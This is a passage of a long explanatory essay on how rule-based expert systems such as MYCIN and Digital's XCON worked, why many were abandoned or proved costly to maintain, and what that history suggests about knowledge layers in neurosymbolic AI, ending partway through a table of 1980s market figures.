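# Expert system brittleness and what it predicts for neurosymbolic AI

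## What an expert system was and what a knowledge layer is

An expert system is a computer program that applies hand-written rules from human specialists to a narrow task, such as choosing an antibiotic for an infected patient. Researchers, many of them at Stanford University, developed the approach in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies adopted it in the 1980s. Many of the commercial programs failed on cases that nobody had foreseen, or cost so much to keep correct that their owners abandoned them. In the 2020s, there has been wide interest in a related idea, which is to make neural networks more reliable by attaching explicit rules to them. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples, and they underlie today's chatbots. How relevant the older failures are to this plan depends on how expert systems worked.

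### The parts of a rule-based system

*An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982), a survey that the US National Bureau of Standards prepared for NASA, divides an expert system into three components. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules of thumb of the field. The working memory holds the data on the current case and the program's conclusions about it so far. The inference engine is a general program that applies the knowledge base to the working memory. A medical system uses the same knowledge base for every patient and builds a new working memory for each one.

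Ordinary software also contains knowledge, but mixes it with the instructions for using it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give the example of a payroll program, which contains a good deal of tax law. If an employee wants to know how two more deductions would change her tax, a programmer has to recode the system to find out. A knowledge-based version could answer using the same tax rules it uses to print the payslips. Separating the knowledge from the instructions also promised easier changes, because the builders could add or remove rules without changing the engine. Gevarter qualified this advantage by inserting the word "ideally" into a quotation about it from the computer scientist Richard Duda.

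Most expert systems stored their knowledge as production rules, IF-THEN statements that act when their conditions match the current facts. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on bacterial infections, had about 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, translates one as follows:

- IF the identity of the organism is not known with certainty, and it is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test), and it is rod-shaped, and it is aerobic,
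- THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the class Enterobacteriaceae.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 that the specialists used to rate how strongly the conditions count for or against the conclusion.

### One cycle of matching and firing

*KR & R* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) describes the simplest kind of inference engine, which runs in a loop. The engine first finds every rule whose conditions the working memory satisfies. It then chooses among those rules, a step called conflict resolution; the crudest method is to take the first match in a fixed order. Finally, it carries out the chosen rule's action ("fires" the rule), which changes the working memory, and the loop begins again.

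In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, Davis and King run a toy system of two rules through two cycles. Rule 1 adds BB if the memory contains the symbol DD and an expression beginning with EE. Rule 2 adds CC and DD if the memory contains XX. The memory starts with XX and the expression (EE FF), among other symbols. In the first cycle, only rule 2 matches because there is no DD yet, so the engine fires it and adds CC and DD. In the second cycle, rule 1 also matches because DD is now present, and the engine adds BB.

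Firing rule 2 triggered rule 1, even though rule 2 doesn't mention rule 1. The two interact only through the working memory, which every rule can inspect. A builder can therefore write each rule as a separate piece of knowledge, and the engine connects them at run time. This also means that adding a new rule can change how old rules behave, even if no one edits them.

### Forward and backward chaining

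Chaining means firing one rule so that its conclusion satisfies the conditions of another, and an engine can do it in either direction. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts. Given the fact A and the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", it concludes B and then C. This method suits tasks in which the data are available at the start and the program has to build something from them. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to check its customers' computer orders, worked this way. According to Gevarter, the drawback is that the engine derives everything that follows from the facts, useful or not, unless other knowledge restrains it.

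In backward chaining, the engine starts from a hypothesis, C, and looks for rules that would establish it. It finds "if B, then C", so it tries to establish B. It then finds "if A, then B", so it tries to establish A, and if no rule yields A, it asks the user. MYCIN worked mainly this way, so *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the project's own account, calls it an "evidence-gathering program".

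A consultation with MYCIN began with a single goal rule. In outline, the rule was that if some organism in the patient requires treatment, and the program has considered possible organisms that no culture has shown, then it should list suitable drugs and pick the best. In Shortliffe's paraphrase of the next steps, the engine tested the first condition by searching for rules about which organisms require treatment, and found one covering organisms associated with significant disease. To apply that rule, the program prompted the physician for the organisms the laboratory had found. It also had to establish that the organism was significant. Five rules could help determine this, and under one of them an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule could infer where a culture had come from, so the program prompted the physician for that too. With the answer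 in working memory, the engine could reason back up the chain to the goal.

The designers varied this procedure according to the kind of fact. The program asked for laboratory results first and used its rules to infer them only if the physician did not have them. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried its rules first. If the physician answered "unknown" and the program could not tell whether a rule's conditions were met, it ignored the rule.

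Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the physicians who supplied the knowledge, could follow and criticise these chains, which was one reason the team settled on rules after trying other representations. Physicians using the program could also type a command at any question and read, in somewhat stilted English, the rule that had prompted it.

### Why companies took up the approach around 1980

Earlier AI programs searched for solutions by generating possibilities and testing them. That worked for games and puzzles, but in practical problems the number of possibilities tends to grow exponentially with the number of factors, and the programs ran out of time. The best-known argument for a different approach came from the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped to start DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from instrument readings. In *The Art of Artificial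 Intelligence* (1977), he argued that a program's problem-solving power is "primarily a consequence of the specialist's knowledge" and depends only secondarily on how general or powerful its inference method is. He pointed out that human experts are also weak outside their specialities, so a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist.

His leading example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. Its builders took MYCIN, removed the rules about infections, and put in 55 rules drawn from one specialist and 100 selected cases. This took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and under 20 person-weeks of engineering. On 150 further cases, its diagnoses agreed with the specialist's roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely they had to match. Both programs used the same engine, so PUFF's competence in lung medicine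 must have come from the new rules, as he claimed. The test is weaker evidence about unusual patients, because the task was narrow, a machine supplied most of the data, and the team had chosen its cases to cover the known range of disease.

Expert systems appealed to companies because a company could buy or borrow an engine, interview its best people, and have a working program within months. *Knowledge Based Systems* (1985), a set of tutorial slides by a member of the team that built an expert system for oil exploration, advised practitioners not to tell the program what to do but to "tell it what to know". Gevarter reported in 1982 that the technology was becoming cost-effective and leaving the university laboratories, and called its uses "virtually limitless". By 1986 Bobrow and colleagues were warning of unrealistic expectations.

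If an expert system's power lies in its knowledge, as Feigenbaum argued, then so do its limits and most of the work of building it. He knew that this knowledge was hard to get, because much of an expert's skill consists of good guesses that no textbook records, and the expert, in his words, "knows more than he is aware of knowing". A knowledge engineer had to interview the expert, write the answers as rules, and test them on case after case. Even though PUFF had only 55 rules, its specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated by the gaps and contradictions this process revealed.

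### Neurosymbolic AI and the knowledge layer

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logical inference. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) describes a typical version, in which an algorithm translates a set of rules into the structure and starting values of a network, which then also learns from data. Other designs keep the neural and symbolic parts separate. Scientific American's November 2025 article *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* mentions systems in which a language model translates a problem into program code and the code computes the answer. The article calls the field's boundaries blurry, and the field's value is also disputed. Richard Sutton, a Turing award winner, told the article's author that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". Much of that dispute concerns the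 best route to human-level intelligence. The promise of reliability is narrower, and it could hold or fail regardless of who is right about that route.

The part of such a system that matters most here is the knowledge layer: the explicit rules, constraints or structured facts that guide or check a neural model. Layers take several forms. A simple one, invented for illustration, might check the refunds that a shop's chatbot promises. The shop has written down its policy:

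- IF the customer bought the item no more than 30 days ago, and the box is unopened, THEN a refund is due.
- IF the item is faulty, THEN a refund is due.
- IF neither rule makes a refund due, THEN the reply must not promise one.

A customer writes that she bought headphones 40 days ago, has not opened the box, and wants her money back. The language model drafts a reply that promises a refund. Before the reply goes out, a program turns the conversation into facts (40 days, unopened, not faulty), and an inference engine uses them to check whether a refund is due. The first rule doesn't apply because she bought the headphones too long ago, and the second doesn't apply because they aren't faulty. The engine reports that the draft conflicts with the rules, so the shop's software blocks it and has the model write another.

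The refund policy is a knowledge base, the extracted facts are a working memory, and the checker could chain backward from "a refund is due" much as MYCIN did from its goal rule. The main novelty is how the facts get in. MYCIN asked a physician closed questions, and Shortliffe considered it an advantage that the program did not have to interpret free text during the consultation. The shop's customer writes free text, which a neural model has to turn into statements that the rules can use. This step, called formalisation, can go wrong even when every rule is right.

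### What "trustworthy" means to the proponents

People who propose knowledge layers often call the result trustworthy, and they mean at least three things by it. One is that the reasons can be traced. The shop can point to the 30-day rule and the 40 days, whereas the reason for a network's output is spread across a very large number of learned values. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, makes this case in the Scientific American article and says traceable reasons would matter in medical and military decisions.

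The system also enforces its constraints. A model that has only learned from examples to follow the refund policy may break it when a customer words a request unusually. A separate check enforces the policy every time, provided the extracted facts are correct.

The strongest claim is a guarantee, meaning a mathematical proof that the system has some property. Tran and colleagues give one for their own design, which translates formulas of propositional logic, the logic of statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", into a small neural network. They prove that the network reaches its lowest energy (a number computed from its state) exactly when the formulas are true. The proof covers the step from the formulas to the network. It does not show whether the formulas express what their writers meant or fit the case at hand, such as whether a shop's written refund policy is the one it intended or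 suits a particular customer's request.

### Brittleness and maintenance burden

Suppose the headphones spent two weeks in a courier's depot, so the customer has had them for only 26 days. A shop assistant would probably see that the 30 days should run from delivery. But the rules count from purchase, and nobody thought of slow couriers, so the checker refuses the refund with the same explanation as before. Brittleness is this kind of sudden failure on a case that the rule writers did not foresee, often with no warning to the user. Bobrow and colleagues identified one source of it when they observed that the explicit knowledge in a typical expert system often does not include a statement of its own limits.

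Maintenance burden is a different problem, the ongoing work of keeping a rule base correct as the world and the task change. The shop extends its refund period over Christmas, starts to sell downloads, and opens a branch in a country with different consumer laws. Each time, somebody has to find the affected rules, rewrite them, and test that the rest still work. XCON's designers had expected production rules to make its knowledge easier to manage. Bobrow and colleagues judged the system a success and well worth its upkeep, but reported that the cost of maintaining it was "still high".

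Brittleness and a heavy maintenance burden can occur separately. Bobrow and colleagues note that the knowledge DENDRAL used to interpret its instrument readings was fairly static, so it could be easy to maintain even if its coverage had gaps. A shop that employs ten people to revise its rules daily may handle nearly every customer well, but at great expense. The problems are still related, because the obvious fix for an unforeseen case is to add another rule, which then has to be kept correct. A brittle system needs some way to detect that a case lies outside its rules and pass it to a person, while a system that is hard to maintain needs fewer rules, more stable ones, or an easier way to revise them.

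There are reasons to expect the new designs to be less brittle and less expensive to maintain. A language model can take in a customer's remark about the courier, which no fixed list of questions would have elicited, and Tran and colleagues describe methods that extract rules from a trained network and revise them when the data contradict them. But the shop's checker failed just as an expert system would have, because it used only the facts its rules mentioned. The comparison therefore has to go through the causes of expert systems' brittleness and high maintenance costs one by one, checking whether each is present in the new designs.

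## XCON at Digital Equipment, 1978 to the 1990s

Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker in Massachusetts, owned the best-documented commercial expert system of the 1980s. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University started building it in December 1978 and called it R1, but Digital's staff called it XCON. McDermott and Digital's engineers published rule counts, test results and error reports, so readers can track XCON's mistakes separately from how much upkeep it needed, at least for the early years.

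### The task and one of the rules

Digital let customers choose from many options, so most of the VAX computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical one had about 90 components, including disk drives, cabinets and cables. Orders often left out a required part or combined incompatible parts. Technical editors corrected each order and prepared assembly instructions for the technicians. Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that this step had become a bottleneck. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate it with ordinary software.

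XCON took in a customer's order, added or substituted parts where necessary, and produced diagrams of where everything should go. It kept the order and the half-finished configuration in working memory. A separate database described each component that Digital supported for the machine, with eight or so properties apiece. McDermott, in *R1* (1980), translates one of the production rules into English. Slightly simplified, it runs:

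- IF the program is currently assigning devices to unibus modules (circuit boards on one of the machine's data channels), and there is a disk drive with two connections that has no controller yet, and the program knows which type of controller the drive needs, and two such controllers have no devices attached, and the program knows how many devices they can support,
- THEN assign the drive to both controllers, and note that the two are now associated and that each supports one device.

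The first condition names a subtask. XCON worked through its subtasks in order, and each rule belonged to one of them, so a rule's writer could rely on whatever the earlier subtasks had settled. If two rules matched and one used all of the other's data plus more, the engine chose the more specific one. This form of conflict resolution let the builders handle an exception by adding a narrower rule and leaving the general one in place.

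At a typical step about three rules could fire next, and configuring an order took around a thousand steps, so a program could not have explored every alternative. McDermott found that with enough knowledge at each step, XCON could choose correctly the first time, without backtracking. The one exception was the sequence of boards on the unibus, where it sometimes had to try a few arrangements. He had expected to write rules that tested each partial configuration and rejected bad ones, but did not need them. This made XCON fast and simple to extend, but left it with no general check on its own work, so mistakes caused by wrong or missing rules went straight into the diagrams.

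### From 250 rules to 750

Sam Fuller, a computer scientist who had moved from Carnegie Mellon to Digital, suggested the project. The manager responsible for the configuration problem wanted to believe in it but would not pay for it. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott recounts that he offered to build a prototype anyway. He spent several days at Digital and studied two configuration manuals. An engineer there, Dick Caruso, had already divided the job into subtasks. The prototype had about 250 rules and took about three person-months, and by April 1979 it could configure simple orders.

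McDermott was lucky to start with the VAX-11/780. It had about 400 components, enough to make the task worth doing but few enough for one person to write the first version. He and Digital nearly began with the PDP-11, another of the company's computer lines, which was giving it more trouble. The PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components, and the constraints on combining them were more ambiguous. McDermott later judged that Digital would probably never have adopted XCON if he had started with the PDP-11.

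McDermott guessed from the prototype's mistakes that it had about half the knowledge it needed. This guess led to a commitment that by the end of September 1979 the program would configure at least 75 per cent of orders correctly and would be easy to correct on the rest. He spent the next five months running orders through it and showing the output to Digital's experts. When an expert found a fault, the two of them discussed it and usually came up with several rules. One fixed the fault, and the others covered related situations the fault had reminded the expert of. Often the fix was to split a rule in two, so that the program could distinguish situations it had been treating as the same.

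He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, by which time the rule base had grown to about 750 rules. The prototype had therefore contained about a third of the knowledge, and special situations had required twice as much as the basic task. This is early evidence of why broad coverage takes so much work. A knowledge engineer can learn the ordinary cases from manuals and a few days of instruction, but the experts supplied most of the exceptions only when they saw a wrong answer on paper.

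Meanwhile Caruso was filling the component database, which had started with fewer than 100 descriptions and needed 420. Digital had no single source for the information, and much of it was not in machine-readable form. Collecting it took about three person-months, the same as writing the original prototype.

### Fifty test orders and a year of problem reports

In October and November 1979 Digital tested whether XCON could replace human configurers. Six experts checked its output on the 50 most recently booked orders, in batches of ten. The first order took them eight hours, the second two hours, and the others about an hour each. After each batch, McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the faults and reran the orders that had gone wrong. XCON made 12 mistakes. Ten of them were at a finer level of detail than human configurers worked at, and all 12 were easy to fix. The experts recommended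 that Digital start using the program in its assembly plants.

The result was less reassuring than it seemed. The team repaired the program between batches, so later orders tested a better version, yet it still made 12 mistakes in 50 orders. Those orders were also a very small sample of what customers could order.

XCON went into regular use in January 1980, and by June it had configured over 500 orders. The technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became its "supervisor", and checked each diagram before it reached the technicians. From May, Digital had a form for reporting problems, which plant staff filled in whenever they believed that a configuration was wrong. Between May and December they did so for about 40 per cent of orders. McDermott found that the reports fell fairly evenly into five groups:

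- a wrong description of a component in the database;
- a wrong rule;
- a missing rule;
- a mistake in typing in the order;
- a misunderstanding by the person who reported the problem.

If each group made up a fifth of the reports, wrong and missing rules affected about 16 per cent of orders and wrong component data another 8 per cent. The remaining reports did not involve the program's knowledge. Its knowledge was at fault in roughly a quarter of orders, about what 12 mistakes in 50 test orders should have led people to expect. But after the test, many people at Digital had expected XCON to configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly before long, and the year's performance disturbed them.

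McDermott's explanation was that XCON was still inexperienced and had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. By June 1980 the average order also had significantly more components than at the time of the test, and the processing time had risen from about two and a half minutes to four. XCON did not flag its bad configurations, so supervisors found them by reading the diagrams. Because of XCON's brittleness, Digital had to do a good deal of checking, but the errors seldom had to reach a customer.

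### The rewrite, and back to 850

In the first half of 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote XCON in OPS5, a newer version of its rule language. The work took about four person-months, longer than he had expected, and reduced the program from about 750 rules to 500. The team removed about 100 rules that only tested whether a subtask had finished, which McDermott had learned were unnecessary, and about 50 that fetched component data the new language made easy to reach. It removed about 150 more by merging duplicates, replacing several specific rules with one general rule, and simplifying the method. It also added about 50 rules, half of them for new abilities. The other half replaced ordinary code for two subtasks. McDermott had originally written that code because the experts had sworn, wrongly, that they had told him everything relevant.

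The new version did slightly more with a third fewer rules, so a rule count is only a rough guide to how much a system knows, though a better one to how much its maintainers have to read. By December the count had climbed back to about 850. McDermott attributes about 100 of the 350 new rules to knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing, and the other 250 to changes in what Digital wanted the program to do.

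The first change followed a plant manager's complaint in July. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, as McDermott had designed it to do. But the plants assembled what the customer had ordered and asked the customer about the rest, so they could not build from XCON's diagrams. McDermott modified the program to configure such orders twice, with and without the additions, which took about 50 rules. Next, plant staff wanted XCON to handle large orders of nearly identical machines tailored to one customer's needs, which took about 100 more. Another 100 let it plan the layout of cabinets in the customer's room. Until then it had set everything out in a straight line, as if the room were endlessly long, so it could not always work out how long the cables should be.

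The July complaint exposed a third kind of failure, different from a gap in coverage or a change in the world. The rules were complete and correct for the task as McDermott understood it, but Digital's plants had a different task. Nobody noticed this during the validation test because the experts judged whether each configuration was right, not whether the plants could use it.

McDermott was pleased that the program could be extended to handle both the double configuration and the customer-specific orders with virtually no change to existing rules. He took this as support for the claim that rule-based programs can grow a piece at a time. But he also concluded from the rewrite that adding knowledge piecemeal tends to produce a convoluted rule base that people find hard to understand, and he thought Digital would probably have to reimplement XCON more than once. By the late 1980s, Digital's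 engineers were rewriting it in RIME, a language they had designed to make changes easier.

### The people who kept it correct

Carnegie Mellon did nearly all the development for the first two years. In 1980 Digital set up its own group under Arnold Kraft, with 12 members by the end of the year. Three collected component data, five maintained and extended the rules, and three worked on getting information to and from the plants and sales offices. Only the rule maintainers needed special training, and they took about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5. In October two of them extended XCON to a second model, the VAX-11/750, and Digital planned to do all further work itself from January 1981.

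Polit describes the same handover less cheerfully. Digital had found that it could not take over the university's program and leave it as it was. Most of the engineers it assigned to XCON were not experts in AI, and none knew the language of the version they received. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over, and by then XCON had about 1,000 rules. Polit concluded that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system, and that a system nobody updates soon becomes obsolete. XCON's early history supports the first point. The prototype took three person-months, but a year later 12 people were looking after it.

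Digital went through much the same process again with XSEL, the "seller's assistant". XSEL helped a sales representative work out what a customer needed and chose a processor, memory, software and devices to match. It then passed this outline order, with any special constraints the customer had, to XCON, which filled in the cabinets, boxes and cables. Carnegie Mellon built XSEL too and delivered it to Digital. XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system, so Digital had to train another set of people.

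That experience persuaded the company to set up a formal training programme. Students took a 14-week introductory course, then spent nine months as apprentices building expert systems at a university or in one of Digital's AI groups. The programme was meant to train people to support Digital's existing systems rather than do research. Trained staff were still scarce, and groups within the company competed for them. Digital eventually created an AI Technology Center to bring the work together and choose projects. A smaller company would have found it hard to copy any of this. Digital had also supplied academic AI laboratories with most of their hardware in the 1970s, so some of its engineers knew the field before XCON existed.

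### Growth to 6,200 rules

XCON kept growing because Digital kept bringing out new computers and options. The fullest account of this period is "R1 Revisited", a 1984 article by Judith Bachant, of Digital, and McDermott. According to a summary of it in KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an anonymous online history, by November 1983 XCON could configure every system that Digital sold in significant volume. Later figures come from a paper on R1-Soar, a research program that reproduced part of XCON's work in a different architecture, and from a 1987 study of XCON's maintainability by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen.

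| Date | Rules | Component descriptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1980 | about 850 | not given | McDermott |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | not given | KubeDojo |
| about 1983 | 2,500 | not given | Polit |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | 5,500 | KubeDojo |
| mid-1980s | 3,300 | over 7,000 | R1-Soar paper |
| 1987 | 6,200 | not given | Soloway, Bachant and Jensen |

The 1987 study also found that about half of the rules, some 3,100, changed each year, or about 12 every working day. The changes included new rules, corrections and deletions, any of which could alter how other rules behaved. The number of rules changed each year was more than four times the number in the whole program that had passed the test in 1979.

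The product line caused most of this work. In 1980, wrong and missing rules accounted for about twice as many problem reports as wrong component data. According to KubeDojo's summary of the 1984 article, faults in the rules later became rare, and missing component descriptions and new products became the larger problem. If so, XCON's rules for the computers it already covered improved a great deal, but its maintenance burden still grew. Some of the people who had configured machines by hand stayed on to review XCON's output and report faults.

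### How accurate it became, and what it saved

Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, states that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and reached an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. That would be a great improvement on 1980 and fits with Digital's continued reliance on the program. But the notes do not define accuracy, and the figure could refer to whole orders or to individual decisions within them. If it refers to orders, a 2 to 5 per cent error rate on 80,000 orders would mean 1,600 to 4,000 wrong configurations, and the error rate was higher on early orders.

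In 1981 McDermott worried that many of XCON's supporters at Digital thought of it as an ordinary program that could one day be finished and free of bugs. He thought it was more like a human expert, who keeps learning and keeps making mistakes. "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead," he wrote. He wondered whether Digital, or any large corporation, was emotionally ready to give real responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible. Digital did so by paying people to catch the program's errors.

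Writers on XCON commonly repeat two figures for its savings. One, $25 million a year, appears in the Middlesex notes and, earlier, in Time's late-1980s article *Putting Knowledge to Work*, which does not explain the figure. The article also puts XCON's start in 1981, though the plants had been using it since January 1980, and describes it as a system to help salesmen choose parts, which was XSEL's job. The other figure, $40 million a year, appears in places such as *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, a blog post that cites no source for it.

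Neither figure comes with a calculation, and it is unclear whether they are net of staff costs. They may differ because they cover different years, or because one includes related systems such as XSEL. Still, the figures would have to be very wrong for XCON not to have paid for itself. If Digital had employed 100 people on it at $100,000 a year each, a generous assumption, they would have cost $10 million a year. Bobrow and colleagues, who knew the maintenance costs well, also thought the system was worth its upkeep. XCON probably made Digital money, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

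### The end of the record

Published information about XCON is sparse after 1989. That year, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, by Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor, reviewed ten years of building configuration systems at the company. O'Connor had been the project's main sponsor at Digital since 1979. There seems to be no published account of when or why the company stopped using XCON. Digital declined during the 1990s, and Compaq bought it in 1998.

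The missing date affects how strong the case is as evidence. If Digital gave up XCON because upkeep had become too expensive, even the most successful expert system of its time eventually failed because of maintenance. If Digital kept it until the products or the company disappeared, a large manufacturer could maintain such a system for as long as the task lasted. The evidence slightly favors the second reading, since a decade after the prototype Digital was still paying to rewrite XCON and had built other systems around it. Companies did not give up on the task either, and AT&T was using its own configurer, PROSE, by 1993. But none of this establishes what happened to XCON in its last years.

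## What became of the other commercial systems

Digital was still paying to rewrite XCON ten years after the first prototype, and few other companies kept an expert system going for so long. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) provides the best evidence on the rest. Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial programs from the early and mid-1980s, located an important subset by telephone, and collected detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

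### Why companies dropped them

The obvious guess is that the abandoned programs did not work or did not pay. Gill concluded that neither explained why so many were short-lived. Four other causes appeared to matter most:

- users did not accept the system;
- the company could not keep the people who had developed it;
- the move from development to maintenance went badly;
- the organisation's priorities changed.

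Gill's sample probably overstates how well the technology did, because a program got into the catalogue only if somebody had publicised it, and many projects never reached that stage. *Contrasting successful and unsuccessful Expert Systems*, a comparison of four cases, counts systems that were never fully implemented among the common failures. But companies also discard much ordinary software within five years, so the loss of two-thirds of the sample does not by itself show that rule-based programs did worse than others.

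Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, instead gives the usual explanation for the end of the boom, which is that the programs were brittle, costly to build and maintain, and hard to adapt. He grants that some projects also failed for the same non-technical reasons as other software. But if brittleness had been the main cause of failure, Gill should have found many programs that missed their performance targets, and he did not.

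Brittleness could still have contributed to the abandonments without showing up in Gill's data. A company sets a program's targets using the cases it has thought of, so a program can meet them, as XCON did, and still disappoint on real orders. Users may also quietly stop consulting a program after a few bad answers, and its owner may then describe the problem as poor user acceptance. Brittleness therefore probably contributed to some of the abandonments that Gill attributed to users, but his findings don't show that it was the leading cause.

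Maintenance is harder to rule out as a cause. Losing a developer is fatal only if the program still needs one, and a handover to maintenance can fail only if there is maintenance to do. These two of Gill's four "managerial" causes may therefore reflect a high maintenance burden. But they would also appear if the upkeep was light and nobody arranged it. A few systems have well-documented endings, and they include examples of both situations.

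### Four endings

Mary Kay Cosmetics had a committee that chose the packaging for new products. The choice matters because a container that reacts with its contents can discolour them or leak. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes how graduate students at the University of North Texas built a program to help the committee. It had just over 40 rules, though one committee member had expected about 500, and the production version cost the company $11,000. It shortened a process of six or more weeks by about four, and nobody reported a design flaw in any package developed with it. The committee soon met only to approve the program's recommendations.

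Then the team needed to add some rules, and nobody at the company knew how. Mary Kay had not trained anyone to maintain the program, had barely involved its computing department, if at all, and had dropped contact with both the university and the firm that sold the underlying software. The director of package design, who had championed the program, had left, and the committee went back to its old meetings.

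This program failed for lack of maintenance, though it needed little. Adding a few rules to a base of 40 is a small job for anyone who knows the language. Vedder and colleagues mostly blame the loss of the program's champion, which seems right, although a program that never needed new rules would have survived that loss.

Three programs from Nokia, the Finnish telecommunications company, ended in other ways. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (2002) reviews eight programs that Nokia's research centre started between 1986 and 1990. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, who wrote the paper, had worked on the programs, so they are well informed but not neutral.

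- DXCON configured telephone exchanges, a task much like XCON's. It was slow, and some operations took half an hour, but staff used it for several hundred deliveries. Nokia stopped using it in about 1997, when its fixed-exchange business had become less important.
- CabCon designed cables. Customers needed such a wide range of structures that its rules could not generate versatile enough designs, and without a graphical interface the users found it clumsy to correct them by hand. It stayed in limited, mostly experimental use until 1996.
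- RFT helped engineers to design radio circuits. Its builders collected design rules from experienced engineers, and found a prototype easy to make but the rules hard to update and maintain. The program also depended on an expensive workstation. Nokia kept only its graphical interface.

DXCON fits Gill's category of changed priorities. RFT had a maintenance problem, among others. CabCon's problem was coverage, but a telephone surveyor could easily have classified it as users not accepting the system.

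Other research casts some doubt on the managerial explanation. Nurminen and colleagues summarise a statistical study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of which were very small and had a single developer. Success was associated with the importance of the problem and the characteristics of the developer, but not with managerial support or the difficulty of the problem. This does not refute Gill, because a one-person program may need less managerial support than a departmental one, but it is a reason to doubt that management is the whole explanation.

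Gill's survey is good evidence that poor performance was not the main reason companies gave up their expert systems, and fair evidence that upkeep often played a part. It does not show how often upkeep was too expensive and how often nobody had been assigned to do it, because Gill's four causes identify the event that ended a program. Distinguishing the two would require data on how often each program's rules had to change and what each change cost. Such figures exist for XCON but for hardly any other system.

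### How small most of them were

XCON was also far larger than the typical system. In 1987 *Expert systems in UK business*, by the consultants d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, updated an earlier survey for the Alvey Directorate, which ran the British government's computing research programme. The consultants approached 15 companies that seemed likely to have interesting experience, including British Telecom, Shell and Unilever. Even in this favourable sample, the average project team had two or three people, and a typical project took between three months and two years of one person's time. The most experienced companies had 8 to 12 systems in use, while some well-known companies had none.

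One of British Telecom's systems used 270 rules to help apprentices find faults in office telephones. A knowledge engineer who had never built an expert system before finished it in 14 weeks, with less than ten days of the expert's time. Because its rules followed sound fault-finding methods, it located some faults that nobody had explicitly entered, so a small rule base did not always fail on faults its writers had not foreseen.

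Companies chose tasks like this on purpose. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that they avoided projects where the expertise was hard to put into words, since there were always simpler ones to do. That may partly explain why brittleness features so little in Gill's results. Brittleness did more to limit what companies tried to build than to end the systems they already had.

The two consultants considered maintaining a knowledge base a serious responsibility, but a far lighter one than maintaining a large program in COBOL, the standard business programming language. They also anticipated one of Gill's findings. Their interviewees called the local manager who protected a project its "father", and some large developments had failed mainly because he was transferred to another job.

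A broader survey from the same year suggests that few companies had got past experiments. *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a report by the London consultancy Butler Cox Foundation for its member companies, drew on replies from 104 of them. Thirteen per cent had a system in operation, 62 per cent had one at the pilot, experimental or development stage, 15 per cent were considering one, and 10 per cent had done nothing. The consultancy nonetheless told its readers that the technology was ready to exploit.

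It also asked suppliers, whose answers were much more favourable. The twenty that replied claimed a total of 4,400 applications, 3,500 of them from two suppliers. They said nearly a third of the applications had at least 5,000 rules or the equivalent. XCON had 6,200 that year, after nine years of work by a large team. It is hard to believe that hundreds of other systems were almost as big, and the suppliers had products to sell.

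*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives the largest count of working systems. It found published records of 440 in business use, nearly all in papers from 1986 or later, and called expert systems "indispensable tools for effective management". This conflicts with Gill less than it seems to, because people write papers about a system when it is new and working, and seldom announce that they have switched it off. If only a third of the 440 lasted another five years, as in Gill's sample, about 150 would have been left.

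The British surveys suggest a similar decline, or at least a lack of growth. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins had expected the number of operational systems to rise sharply within a year. A decade later, Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney (1997) surveyed British organisations again in *The use of expert systems in business transformation*. They found that the technology was used very little, and often in routine roles.

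### A market much smaller than the forecasts

The companies that sold expert system software had troubles that only partly overlapped with those of their customers. Many of them sold a "shell", an inference engine with an empty knowledge base for the customer to fill. Market researchers expected this business to grow quickly. Butler Cox collected estimates of 1986 spending that ranged from $400 million to $1 billion in the United States and from $80 million to $160 million in Europe. The general forecast was that European spending would grow five to ten times by 1992. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, also writing in the late 1980s, expected growth of over 30 per cent a year well into the 1990s. According to Gill, one market predicted to be worth $4 billion turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller.

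Paul Harmon, who edited a monthly newsletter on the industry, compared his own forecasts with what vendors told him. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), his review of the previous year, has these estimates of American sales:

| Type of tool | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sold in 1989 | 1989 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized, for PCs and workstations | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 | $30 million |
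| Mainframe | 175 | 400 | 237 | $22 million |

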